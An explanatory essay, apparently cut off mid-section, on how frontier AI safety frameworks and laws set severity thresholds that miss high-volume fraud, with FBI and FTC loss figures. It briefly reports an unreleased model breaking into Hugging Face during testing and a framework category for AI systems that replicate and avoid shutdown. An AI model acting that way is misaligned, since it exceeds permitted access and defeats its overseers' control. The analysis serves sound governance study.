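# Why AI safety thresholds based on severity miss high-volume, low-severity misuse

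## What are frontier safety frameworks, and what is high-volume misuse?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which model abilities would call for stronger safeguards and what it will do once a model has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current general-purpose models. Most frameworks focus on very large-scale harm, such as a deliberately released disease, a crippling attack on a power grid, or an AI system that its developer can no longer control. High-volume misuse, by contrast, is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm through a great many small incidents. Fraud, harassment and fake sexual images are the usual examples.

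Two hypothetical cases show how much these differ. In the first, someone with a little university biology wants to make a dangerous pathogen and asks a language model for the knowledge they lack. If the model provides it and nothing else stops them, thousands of people may die. In the second, a fraud operation uses a model to write a hundred thousand text messages that pretend to come from a bank, a parcel service or a relative in trouble. Nearly everyone deletes the message, but a few people lose a few hundred dollars each.

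Developers wrote their frameworks with cases like the first in mind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation that introduced the concept, lists help with biological weapons among the three dangers that frameworks most often cover. The fraud would not reach the thresholds in most frameworks, because writing a plausible message requires none of the abilities they cover. Companies can still address fraud through other safety work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says in a footnote that the company's wider safety work also deals with many harms below the framework's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

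### What a framework contains

Frontier safety frameworks go by different names, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) treat them all as company policies in which a developer describes how it manages risk and argues that its practices keep the risk acceptable.

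A typical framework sets out a few areas of danger, how and how often the company will test for them, and the safeguards the company will apply. Some safeguards stop customers from getting harmful help from the model. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's controls. Many frameworks also specify when the company would stop a release or halt development, and who at the company decides.

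The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers that includes Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, gives the industry's reasons for writing a separate document about the largest harms in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Many developers already have general policies for a broad range of risks, and the framework adds further scrutiny for the few that could be extreme. Ordinary risk management can learn from accidents, but when a harm happens all at once or can't be undone, the first accident may already be catastrophic. Developers therefore have to prepare for abilities that no model yet has. The Forum points to nuclear energy, finance and national security as fields that also take exceptional precautions against certain risks.

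### What a capability threshold does

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. To set one, the developer writes a threat model, which describes how somebody could use the model's help to cause severe harm, and then identifies the abilities the model would need for that to work. In the pathogen case, a model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, roughly, if it gives a novice real help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Such a gain over a baseline is usually called uplift.

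From there the procedure is a conditional one:

1. The developer tests the model and tries to draw out the most it can do, so as not to underestimate it.
2. It compares the result with the threshold. If the model falls short, the framework calls for nothing beyond the usual protections in that area.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what goes in and comes out, watch for suspicious accounts, restrict who can use the model, and tighten security against theft.
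4. The developer then judges whether the model is safe enough with those safeguards in place. If not, it withholds the model or stops work on it.

The Frontier Model Forum treats steps 2 and 4 as separate thresholds, one for what the model can do and one for the risk that remains after safeguards. In its view, this "if-then" structure keeps a company from spending heavily on protections against abilities its models lack, and gives it a fixed trigger for acting when they gain them. OpenAI uses two levels of ability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

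OpenAI went through the whole sequence in 2026 with a model named Astra, this time for computer attacks. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI used both automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In case Astra had seen the test's contents in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it built working attacks against both. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

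OpenAI had meanwhile delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, against 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one attempt in twelve for other safeguards to catch, including classifiers that look for misuse and monitors that can stop a task midway. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It then judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

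OpenAI had responded similarly in biology a year earlier. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and extra security controls. Thresholds therefore do affect what companies do, though the companies can revise them. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework, two weeks before the company declared that Astra had crossed one of the framework's thresholds.

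### Who publishes frameworks

METR proposed the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its framework that September, and OpenAI published a trial version of its own late in the year. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such frameworks. Four more have signed since.

By METR's count, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The Frontier Model Forum had put the number at "more than a dozen" that June, but METR's figure is firmer because it names every company, while the Forum named only its own six members. METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that six companies had agreed to the commitments, at the summit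 or afterwards, but had published no framework by about the same date: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

Although they share a label, the twelve documents differ in what they contain. METR finds capability thresholds in nine of them; those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have none. Nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Cohere's and NVIDIA's cover harms in particular fields as well as catastrophes, so general statements about what the frameworks cover apply to most of them but not all.

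Companies often revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of ratings by an advocacy group, reports that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI became fuller as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. It also notes that the frameworks sometimes still lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

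Laws now require some developers to have frontier safety frameworks, which were once voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law binds five to eight companies. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The California law took effect in January 2026. New York's follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing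 a code of practice, which also requires a framework.

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains the thinking behind California's SB 53. The law relies on companies to design their own ways of managing risk, because they hold much of the technical knowledge, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. The scope of a company's framework therefore affects public oversight. SB 53 calls for thresholds on catastrophic risk, so the reports and checks based on those thresholds will also concern catastrophic risk.

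### Severity, count and expected harm

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. The term excludes accidents and cases where a model acts against its developer's wishes, though many frameworks also cover those cases.

The severity of an incident is the damage that one incident does. The incident count is the number of incidents in a given period, such as a year. In the fraud operation described earlier, if one recipient in a thousand pays $500 (a rate chosen for easy arithmetic), a hundred thousand messages produce 100 thefts and a loss of $50,000, which is a case for a local police force. A hundred such operations produce 10,000 thefts and a loss of $5 million. The total rises because there are more incidents, even though each victim loses the same amount and no single operation is more dangerous.

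Expected harm is the average harm per period. For frequent incidents, it is severity times count. A catastrophe's count is zero in almost any given year, so for rare incidents we multiply severity by probability instead. For example, an attack that would do $50 billion of damage and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a year has an expected harm of $5 million a year. We can therefore use expected harm to compare the pathogen with the text messages.

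The hypothetical attack and frauds are equal on that scale, but they have little else in common. The frauds take $5 million every year, and someone with good records could add up the losses. The attack does no harm in 9,999 years out of 10,000, and nobody can look up its probability. A person might reasonably pay more to prevent the attack than the average suggests, because society could absorb the frauds but might not recover from the attack. Other harms, such as a death or a fake sexual image of a schoolgirl, are hard to include in the calculation because they have no obvious price.

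A comparison of AI's effects should count only the fraud losses that would not have happened without AI. If the hundred operations would have sent their messages anyway, with hired writers or an old template, the model saved them some work but left the victims no worse off.

The frameworks give little help in calculating expected harm. Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer should state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, the two numbers used in that calculation. They scored the twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25 per cent on this point. Many thresholds use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A reader therefore cannot use a framework to work out how much expected harm from a catastrophe the developer would tolerate and compare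 it with the harm from a year of fraud.

A developer using a safety framework assesses the worst harm that a model makes possible, but the total harm also depends on how often people use the model for less serious misuse. For example, if a company halves the price of a model, the model gains no new ability and crosses no threshold, but a fraud operation can send twice as many messages for the same money.

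In a September 2026 paper, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, observes that the industry's proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The article also lists questions to watch at an upcoming policy conference, including whether one framework can cover both catastrophic risk and everyday harms. That may be impossible, or it may be unnecessary. If the small harms add up to little, or if other rules and teams already limit them, a

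narrow framework can safely leave them out.

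## Which harms do the published thresholds cover and exclude?

Most frontier safety frameworks leave out fraud, harassment and fake sexual images. Some set a threshold of deaths or dollar losses so high that no ordinary crime comes near it. Others set a lower threshold but count only the harm from a single incident. However, a few phrases in these documents could allow a developer to add small harms together.

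OpenAI published the criteria it used to choose which risks to track under its Preparedness Framework. The framework's current text still appears to be version 2, from April 2025, although OpenAI is rewriting it. In an August 2026 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for its stronger safeguards. Astra seemed close to the Critical threshold, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin reports that OpenAI no longer thinks the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, fits the systems it now builds.

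In Version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. When Astra reached that level on 1 September, OpenAI still referred readers to the April 2025 version. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned a framework for training practices that the company was still working on. In November, OpenAI gave another model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same "Critical" rating, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Both events that prompted the rewrite involved models that could do unexpectedly serious damage, so neither gives OpenAI an obvious reason to include small, frequent crimes in the new version.

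### How high the bars are

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It deliberately set this threshold high so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size. The fraud operation in the earlier example stole $50,000, so it would take four million such operations to steal $200 billion.

OpenAI set a second, much lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. This framework explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The financial threshold in the Preparedness Framework is at least 200 times higher. OpenAI keeps both documents in force. When it announced the new one, OpenAI (2026)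 described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

California's SB 53 sets the lower figures. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act originally required 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but as amended in 2026 it closely follows California's definition.

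Unlike OpenAI, other developers describe severity in words rather than numbers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, refers to existential threats and destabilised global systems. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets several thresholds at the point where a model's help would result in additional "expected harm at severe scale".

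The EU AI Act is broader. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum for deaths or losses.

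The table compares how these definitions would treat a year of separate frauds.

| Text | Harm that counts | Could a year of separate frauds qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only if the total were that large, and the risk met four other criteria |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses in one incident | Not under the stated figures |
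| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage or loss, in one incident | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's definition | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Existential threats or destabilised global systems | Only if the frauds together destabilised such a system |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Possibly, depending on the meaning of "severe scale" |
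| EU AI Act | Significant impact that can spread at scale | Possibly, if the risk is specific to the most advanced models |

### What "single incident" does to a sum

Suppose that 20,000 unconnected gangs each run the $50,000 fraud in the same year. Together they take $1 billion from two million people, but the largest incident is still $50,000, or one twenty-thousandth of the legal threshold. If the number of gangs doubles, the total loss doubles but the largest incident stays the same size, so no number of these frauds can reach the threshold. A single attack on a payment company could reach it by causing slightly more than $1 billion in losses.

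The rule works the same way for deaths. If 51 people killed themselves after 51 unrelated blackmailers threatened them with fake sexual images, the deaths would count as 51 incidents under the law, with one death each.

Whether a severity threshold covers high-volume misuse depends largely on what counts as one incident. If a single gang used a model to rob two million people under one plan, a regulator could reasonably treat the campaign as one incident. The case for counting the crimes together is much weaker if unconnected gangs commit them, even if they all use the same model in the same way.

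OpenAI's definition covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" those that meet the single-incident figures, so a risk could in principle qualify without meeting them. But the document gives no other measure of severity, and none of its four risk categories (cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) is specifically for ordinary fraud.

The thresholds also depend on whether an AI system or a person commits the crime. OpenAI's loss of control category includes actions by an AI system that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them. California's law has a similar list, which specifies that theft includes theft by false pretences, a form of fraud. An AI system that cheated people out of their savings on its own could fall within the law if the incident were large enough. If a person directed the system to do the same thing,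 the fraud would generally fall outside this part of the law, even though the harm to the victims would be the same.

The single-incident rule makes reporting more practical. When OpenAI learns of a possible safety incident, it investigates the cause, scope and impact, then checks whether the law requires a report by a certain deadline. A company can do this for an event that happened at a particular time, but it is much harder for a year of frauds by thousands of strangers, which have no common cause and no obvious date from which to set a deadline. A law that covered their combined harm would need a different duty, such as a regular report on total misuse.

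### OpenAI's five criteria, applied to mass fraud

The Preparedness Framework doesn't require severe harm to come from a single incident, so its definition doesn't by itself exclude smaller harms that add up to a severe total. But a capability becomes a Tracked Category, with regular tests and thresholds, only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, of which severity is one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists them as "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable".

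OpenAI considers a risk plausible if it can identify a way frontier AI would lead to severe harm. For mass fraud, the path is simple. Models write the messages and hold the conversations, so more people receive them and more people pay. Each step already happens without AI. It is uncertain whether the additional losses could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but that question falls under the severity criterion.

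Mass fraud meets the second criterion less easily. OpenAI calls a risk measurable only if capability tests closely track the potential for severe harm. A company can test how convincing a model's scam messages are, but the result does little to predict how many messages criminals will send or how many the banks will stop. Fraud losses can be measured, since victims report them and governments publish totals, but the criterion requires a test of the model rather than a record of past losses.

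OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives an amount of damage but no period of time, so whether a continuing harm qualifies depends on the period over which it is counted. If AI added $20 billion a year to fraud losses, the total would fall far short of the threshold in any single year but would reach $200 billion, enough to qualify, after ten years. OpenAI probably had a single catastrophe in mind, in which case the period hardly matters.

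An outcome meets the "net new" criterion if people could not already bring it about without frontier AI, using the tools of, for example, 2021. Criminals were stealing money by text message long before then, but OpenAI says an outcome can also be new because of its scale, its cost or the kind of person who can achieve it. For example, one person might use AI to hold 10,000 personal conversations with potential victims at the same time, in their own languages, for a few hundred dollars. In 2021 that would have taken a large organisation with a large payroll. This fraud may therefore count as new if the description of the outcome includes its scale, its price and the fact that one person can carry it out. The baseline excludes all frontier AI, so the outcome would not be disqualified because a rival company's chatbot already made it possible.

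Mass fraud most clearly fails OpenAI's last criterion, which requires that the severe harm be felt as soon as it occurs, or be inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy it. Fraud losses build up over months and years, during which banks can block payments, police can arrest gangs, and AI companies can close accounts. Society can learn from early thefts before many more occur, which it could not do with an engineered pandemic.

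This is a good reason to treat the two risks differently, but it assumes that somebody will use the extra time to carry out a feasible remedy. The remedy may also come too late for individual victims. A bank often can't recover money that has gone abroad, and nobody can reliably remove an image once thousands of people have copied it. But OpenAI applies the criterion to the severe harm as a whole, so permanent damage to one person does not satisfy it.

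Mass fraud therefore fails the speed criterion, probably fails the measurement criterion, and could pass or fail the severity and novelty criteria depending on the facts and how the fraud is described. Even if someone proved that AI-assisted fraud cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, OpenAI could still exclude it under the framework's criteria.

OpenAI also gives little attention to cheaper models in the framework's testing rules. It applies the framework to every new frontier model it plans to release and to other systems with unexpectedly large gains in ability. If a model has not reached the High threshold, smaller or compressed versions of it ordinarily need no additional safety measures. That makes sense when the concern is maximum ability, since a compressed version is rarely more capable than the original. But the compressed version may be much cheaper to run, which helps a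 fraud operation just as a price cut would.

### Why OpenAI removed persuasion, and how it partly returned

OpenAI's framework used to track persuasion, a risk much closer to fraud. In the first version, which OpenAI (2023) published as a trial, a model at the Critical level could produce content that would convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, whereas a successful scam does this to one person.

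Version 2 removed the persuasion category in April 2025. OpenAI said that many of the problems with AI persuasion needed solutions from society as a whole and that persuasion did not fit the new criteria, but it did not say which criteria persuasion failed. It planned to address the risk in other ways, including rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also supported technical standards and state laws to help people identify where content came from. Most of these measures concern politics or the origin of content. Only the rules on model behaviour and the investigations of misuse seem likely to affect someone who uses a model to gain a widow's trust and take her savings.

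In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the argument unconvincing. He accepted that society would have to deal with many aspects of persuasion, and that other teams at OpenAI should handle its moderate forms. But he argued that if a model could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, no response from society would be adequate, even with advance warning. He also thought OpenAI should track such an ability before it became a problem, since early warning is the purpose of a preparedness framework. When he asked OpenAI's model o3, it recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a Research Category, OpenAI's term for a risk it studies without setting thresholds. That suggestion was modest, though a chatbot's opinion is weak evidence.

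Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to watch for a superhuman persuader, but he was content to leave moderate risks, such as a model that writes competent scam messages, to others. So even if OpenAI had kept the original category, a large increase in ordinary fraud would probably not have reached the threshold.

Persuasion partly returned in May 2026 under the name "harmful manipulation". The Frontier Governance Framework defines this as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, such as through influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI probably brought it back more because of the law than because of the critics. It wrote the framework partly to comply with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess.

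OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for the new category, harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and does not yet estimate the severity and probability of this risk as it does for the others. It believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This may well be right, because an influence campaign depends on how people use a model over time. The same argument applies to fraud, but OpenAI's examples of manipulation are political.

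### Where the texts already count volume

OpenAI considers the number of incidents in its High threshold for cybersecurity, which covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. The company gives two ways a model might do this: by carrying out complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful software flaws. Its description of the resulting danger includes "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". A model could reach this threshold without enabling any attack that was previously impossible.

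One important exception is that OpenAI tracks the risk of more attacks of a familiar kind. These attacks would do their damage over time, much as fraud does, and defenders would have time to respond to some of them. But OpenAI seems to accept here that a large enough increase in the number of attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

The exception is still limited, because both of OpenAI's examples require technical skill, while a fraudulent text message exploits a person's trust without breaking into anything. The word "including" before the examples leaves some room for other bottlenecks, and one could argue that the labour of writing to victims is one of them. The Frontier Governance Framework makes that argument harder, because its example of a Tier 2 model can both increase the volume of existing attacks and show technical novelty in finding flaws. Its examples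 for Tier 1, the lowest level, include coordinated campaigns against several organisations without such novelty.

One of OpenAI's Research Categories, "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", comes even closer to counting cumulative harm. It covers an AI system that can survive, copy itself, obtain resources, avoid shutdown and commit illegal acts that "collectively constitute causing severe harm". The word "collectively" means that thousands of small thefts could count together, which a single-incident rule would prevent. This applies whether the system acted on its own initiative or on someone's instructions.

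OpenAI is therefore willing to add up small crimes when one self-sustaining system commits them all, because that system is a common cause that somebody could, at least in theory, test and stop. It could also have counted the crimes of thousands of human criminals together because they use the same model, but its framework has no category that does so.

Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm at severe scale" could also be read to cover high-volume, low-severity misuse. In the sense used earlier, expected harm would be $1 billion both for two million additional thefts of $500 each and for a 1 in 100 chance of a $100 billion attack. The words "expected harm" do not require the company to count the attack and ignore the thefts.

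The rest of the wording is more restrictive. Google DeepMind gave no number for "severe scale", so an outsider can't tell whether $1 billion would be enough. The thresholds that use the phrase are also limited to certain situations, such as help with high-impact cyberattacks. The threshold most likely to cover fraud is the one for harmful manipulation, which concerns models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts". The text would allow Google DeepMind to identify a decision about one's life savings as such a context, but doesn't require it to.

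### Broader approaches

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to covering everyday harms than the frameworks do. Besides the four risks that every signatory must assess, it lists examples of others that developers should consider when they look for systemic risks under the AI Act, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. A developer must still decide whether such a risk meets the Act's definition. The requirement that the risk be specific to the most advanced models is a serious obstacle, because older and smaller models can also produce fake sexual images and write scam messages.

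OpenAI has made little use of this flexibility. Its Frontier Governance Framework addresses only the Code's four compulsory categories. It uses "systemic" for both catastrophic risks under California's law and systemic risks under the EU AI Act, and explains the combined term through severe harm and the Californian figures. Someone who read only this document would have little idea that the European definition includes fundamental rights or the number of people a model reaches.

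The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives these harms more prominence than the frameworks do. Its chapter on malicious use has a section on AI-generated content and criminal activity, which covers scams, blackmail and sexual deepfakes. It also has sections on manipulation and on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, the two areas on which the frameworks concentrate. An assessment can cover more harms because it doesn't have to set rules for when a company should stop a release.

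Among developers, Cohere comes closest to the opposite approach. Its framework has no capability thresholds and starts with how its customers, mainly businesses, will use its models. Its examples of harm include malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination, all of which can occur in large numbers without any single catastrophe. But Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies, including Cohere, low marks for stating their risk tolerance. Cohere's framework covers common harms but does not set a total at which they would become unacceptable.

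## How much money do fraud and cybercrime take, and how much involves AI?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints from the public in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024. These figures come from its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the largest official count of internet crime in the United States. The FBI attributes $17.7 billion of the losses and 452,868 of the complaints to what it calls cyber-enabled fraud, in which criminals use the internet or other technology to deceive people.

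Investment fraud took $8.6 billion, most of it through fake cryptocurrency investments. Typically, a stranger contacts the victim by text message or on a dating app, then steers them to a fake trading platform that shows invented profits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the criminals demand "taxes" and "fees", then disappear. Business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a company's accounts to redirect payments, cost $3 billion, and fake technical support cost $2.1 billion.

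By comparison, victims reported only $32 million in losses from ransomware, software that locks a computer until the owner pays. The FBI warns that this figure is artificially low because it normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and because some organisations report an attack without giving any loss. The $21 billion is therefore mostly money that people handed to fraudsters, and it omits much of the damage from cyberattacks.

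The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, separately counted $15.9 billion in scam losses for 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The FTC (2026) announced in June that about $3.5 billion of that went to imposter scams, in which the criminal poses as a bank, a government office or someone else the victim trusts. Nearly 180 organisations, including other government agencies, pass reports to the FTC, so adding the two agencies' totals would probably count some thefts twice. Both agencies also deal mainly with American victims, so worldwide losses must be higher.

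### What the FBI counts as AI-related

The FBI first counted complaints related to AI in its 2025 report, which recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of all losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, business email compromise for $30 million, and romance and similar scams for $19 million. Victims reported just over $5 million in losses from "family in distress" calls with cloned voices, which AARP, an organisation for older Americans, gives as its first example of AI-driven fraud.

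The mean loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the mean for all complaints. Most of this difference comes from investment fraud, which has a mean loss of $118,500 and makes up 19 per cent of AI-related complaints but only 7 per cent of all complaints. Without investment fraud, the means are $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

Some difference remains within investment fraud, where AI-related complaints had a mean loss of $145,000. AI may have made those frauds more persuasive. Criminals may also use their best tools on richer targets, or people who lose more may write more detailed complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

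The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it refers to artificial intelligence, whether or not anyone has established that the criminal used it. A complaint about a fake fund with an "AI trading robot" could get the label even if the robot never existed and a person wrote every message. A victim who spent three months chatting with a language model, believing it was a person, would have no reason to mention AI.

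### All fraud, noticed AI and caused harm

Three different quantities often appear under the name of AI fraud.

| Quantity | What it includes | Amount in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All fraud | Every theft by deception, with or without AI | $17.7 billion in cyber-enabled fraud reported to the FBI |
| Fraud in which a victim noticed AI | Complaints that mention AI, rightly or wrongly | $893 million reported to the FBI, including some crimes other than fraud |
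| Fraud that AI caused | Losses that would not have happened without AI | Unknown |

Victims' reports can understate how much fraud involves AI and still overstate how much fraud AI causes. Suppose criminals commit 100 frauds and take $10,000 each time. They use AI in 60 of the frauds, and ten of those victims notice the AI and report it, so reported AI-related losses are $100,000. AI was involved in losses of $600,000, six times the reported amount. But if the criminals could have carried out 55 of those 60 frauds just as well without AI, then AI caused only five, with losses of $50,000, half the reported amount.

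They can also understate both. If only 20 of the 60 frauds would have succeeded without AI, then AI caused $400,000 of the losses, four times what the victims reported. The losses in which victims notice AI can therefore be higher or lower than the losses AI caused.

A scam can involve AI without AI having caused the loss. According to the FBI, organised groups in Southeast Asia run much of the cryptocurrency investment fraud and use victims of human trafficking as forced labour. If a chatbot takes over one worker's conversations and gets the same sums from the same people, it has replaced labour but caused none of the thefts. If the worker instead uses the chatbot to hold ten conversations at once rather than two, the thefts from the extra victims may count as AI-caused, provided that another gang would not have robbed them anyway.

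Published accounts of the FBI's figure often don't separate losses in which criminals used AI from losses that AI caused. The security news site SecureWorld calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling" in *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). It is plausibly a minimum for the first kind of loss, but that doesn't make it a minimum for the second. In *AI and Cryptocurrency Scams Are Costing Americans Billions, FBI Reports*, the security company Fortra says AI has played a role in increasing losses. Fortra sells protection against such attacks, and the FBI has no AI count for earlier years, so no one can calculate an increase from its data.

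The FBI makes a similar unsupported inference. It counts $632 million of the more than $8 billion in investment losses as AI-related, and takes the gap as proof that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Many victims probably don't, but the gap would look the same if most of the criminals had used no AI, so it doesn't prove the FBI's claim. IBTimes UK's *Older Americans Report $3B Lost to Fraud in 2025* is more careful, noting that the FTC's data do not establish how much AI contributed to the rise in losses.

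### How much goes unreported

Most victims never file a complaint, because they are ashamed, think it pointless, or don't yet know they have been defrauded. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the FBI contacted 10,143 victims of cryptocurrency investment schemes, and 77 per cent of them had been unaware that the investment was a scam, according to National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Report on Older-Adult Consumer Fraud*. The FBI found these people while the fraud was still going on, so the percentage doesn't apply to victims in general. But people who don't realise they are being defrauded are also unlikely to notice any use of AI in the scheme.

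Estimates of the true total depend heavily on how they correct for unreported losses. People aged 60 and over reported $3 billion in losses to the FTC for 2025, but the FTC estimated their actual losses at between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion, about four to forty times the reported amount, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). The range was nearly as wide a year earlier, at $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion in the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025).

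Estimates of total losses depend most on how they treat large losses. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) quotes the FTC's admission that the extent of under-reporting is poorly understood, particularly when losses are high. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* puts the share of victims who report at between 2 and 6.7 per cent. At the higher rate, there are roughly 15 real losses for each reported one, and $3 billion in reports becomes $45 billion. But about 70 per cent of the $3 billion came from people who lost at least $100,000. If all such people reported their losses, only the remaining $900 million would need multiplying, and the total would be less than $16 billion.

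The FTC estimated that fraud losses among victims of all ages could have been as high as $195.9 billion in 2024. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* rounds this to $196 billion and presents it as the FTC's estimate of what Americans lost. Leaving out "as high as" can make an upper estimate look like a measurement.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, uses a simpler method. It multiplies the FBI's total by 7.1, because a 2017 federal survey found that about 14 per cent of fraud victims reported their losses to law enforcement. This gives $148.2 billion for 2025. Its report *The Scam Economy* calls the multiplier conservative, since some studies imply one of 20 to 25. Those multipliers would raise the FBI's $21 billion to between $418 billion and $522 billion.

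The group is open about its method, but the method has weaknesses besides the age of the survey. The survey measures the share of victims who report, which may differ from the share of losses reported, because someone who loses a house may be much more likely to call the police than someone who loses $50. The FBI's total also includes $3 billion in business email compromise, where the victims are often companies, and a survey of individuals is weak evidence of how often companies report.

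The federation multiplies the AI-related losses too, to get $6.3 billion. In its announcement, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), it wrongly says AI-enabled fraud "added another" $6.3 billion, when the FBI's total already includes the AI-related complaints. The calculation also assumes that victims who don't file complaints would have mentioned AI as often as those who do.

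### A few large losses carry most of the money

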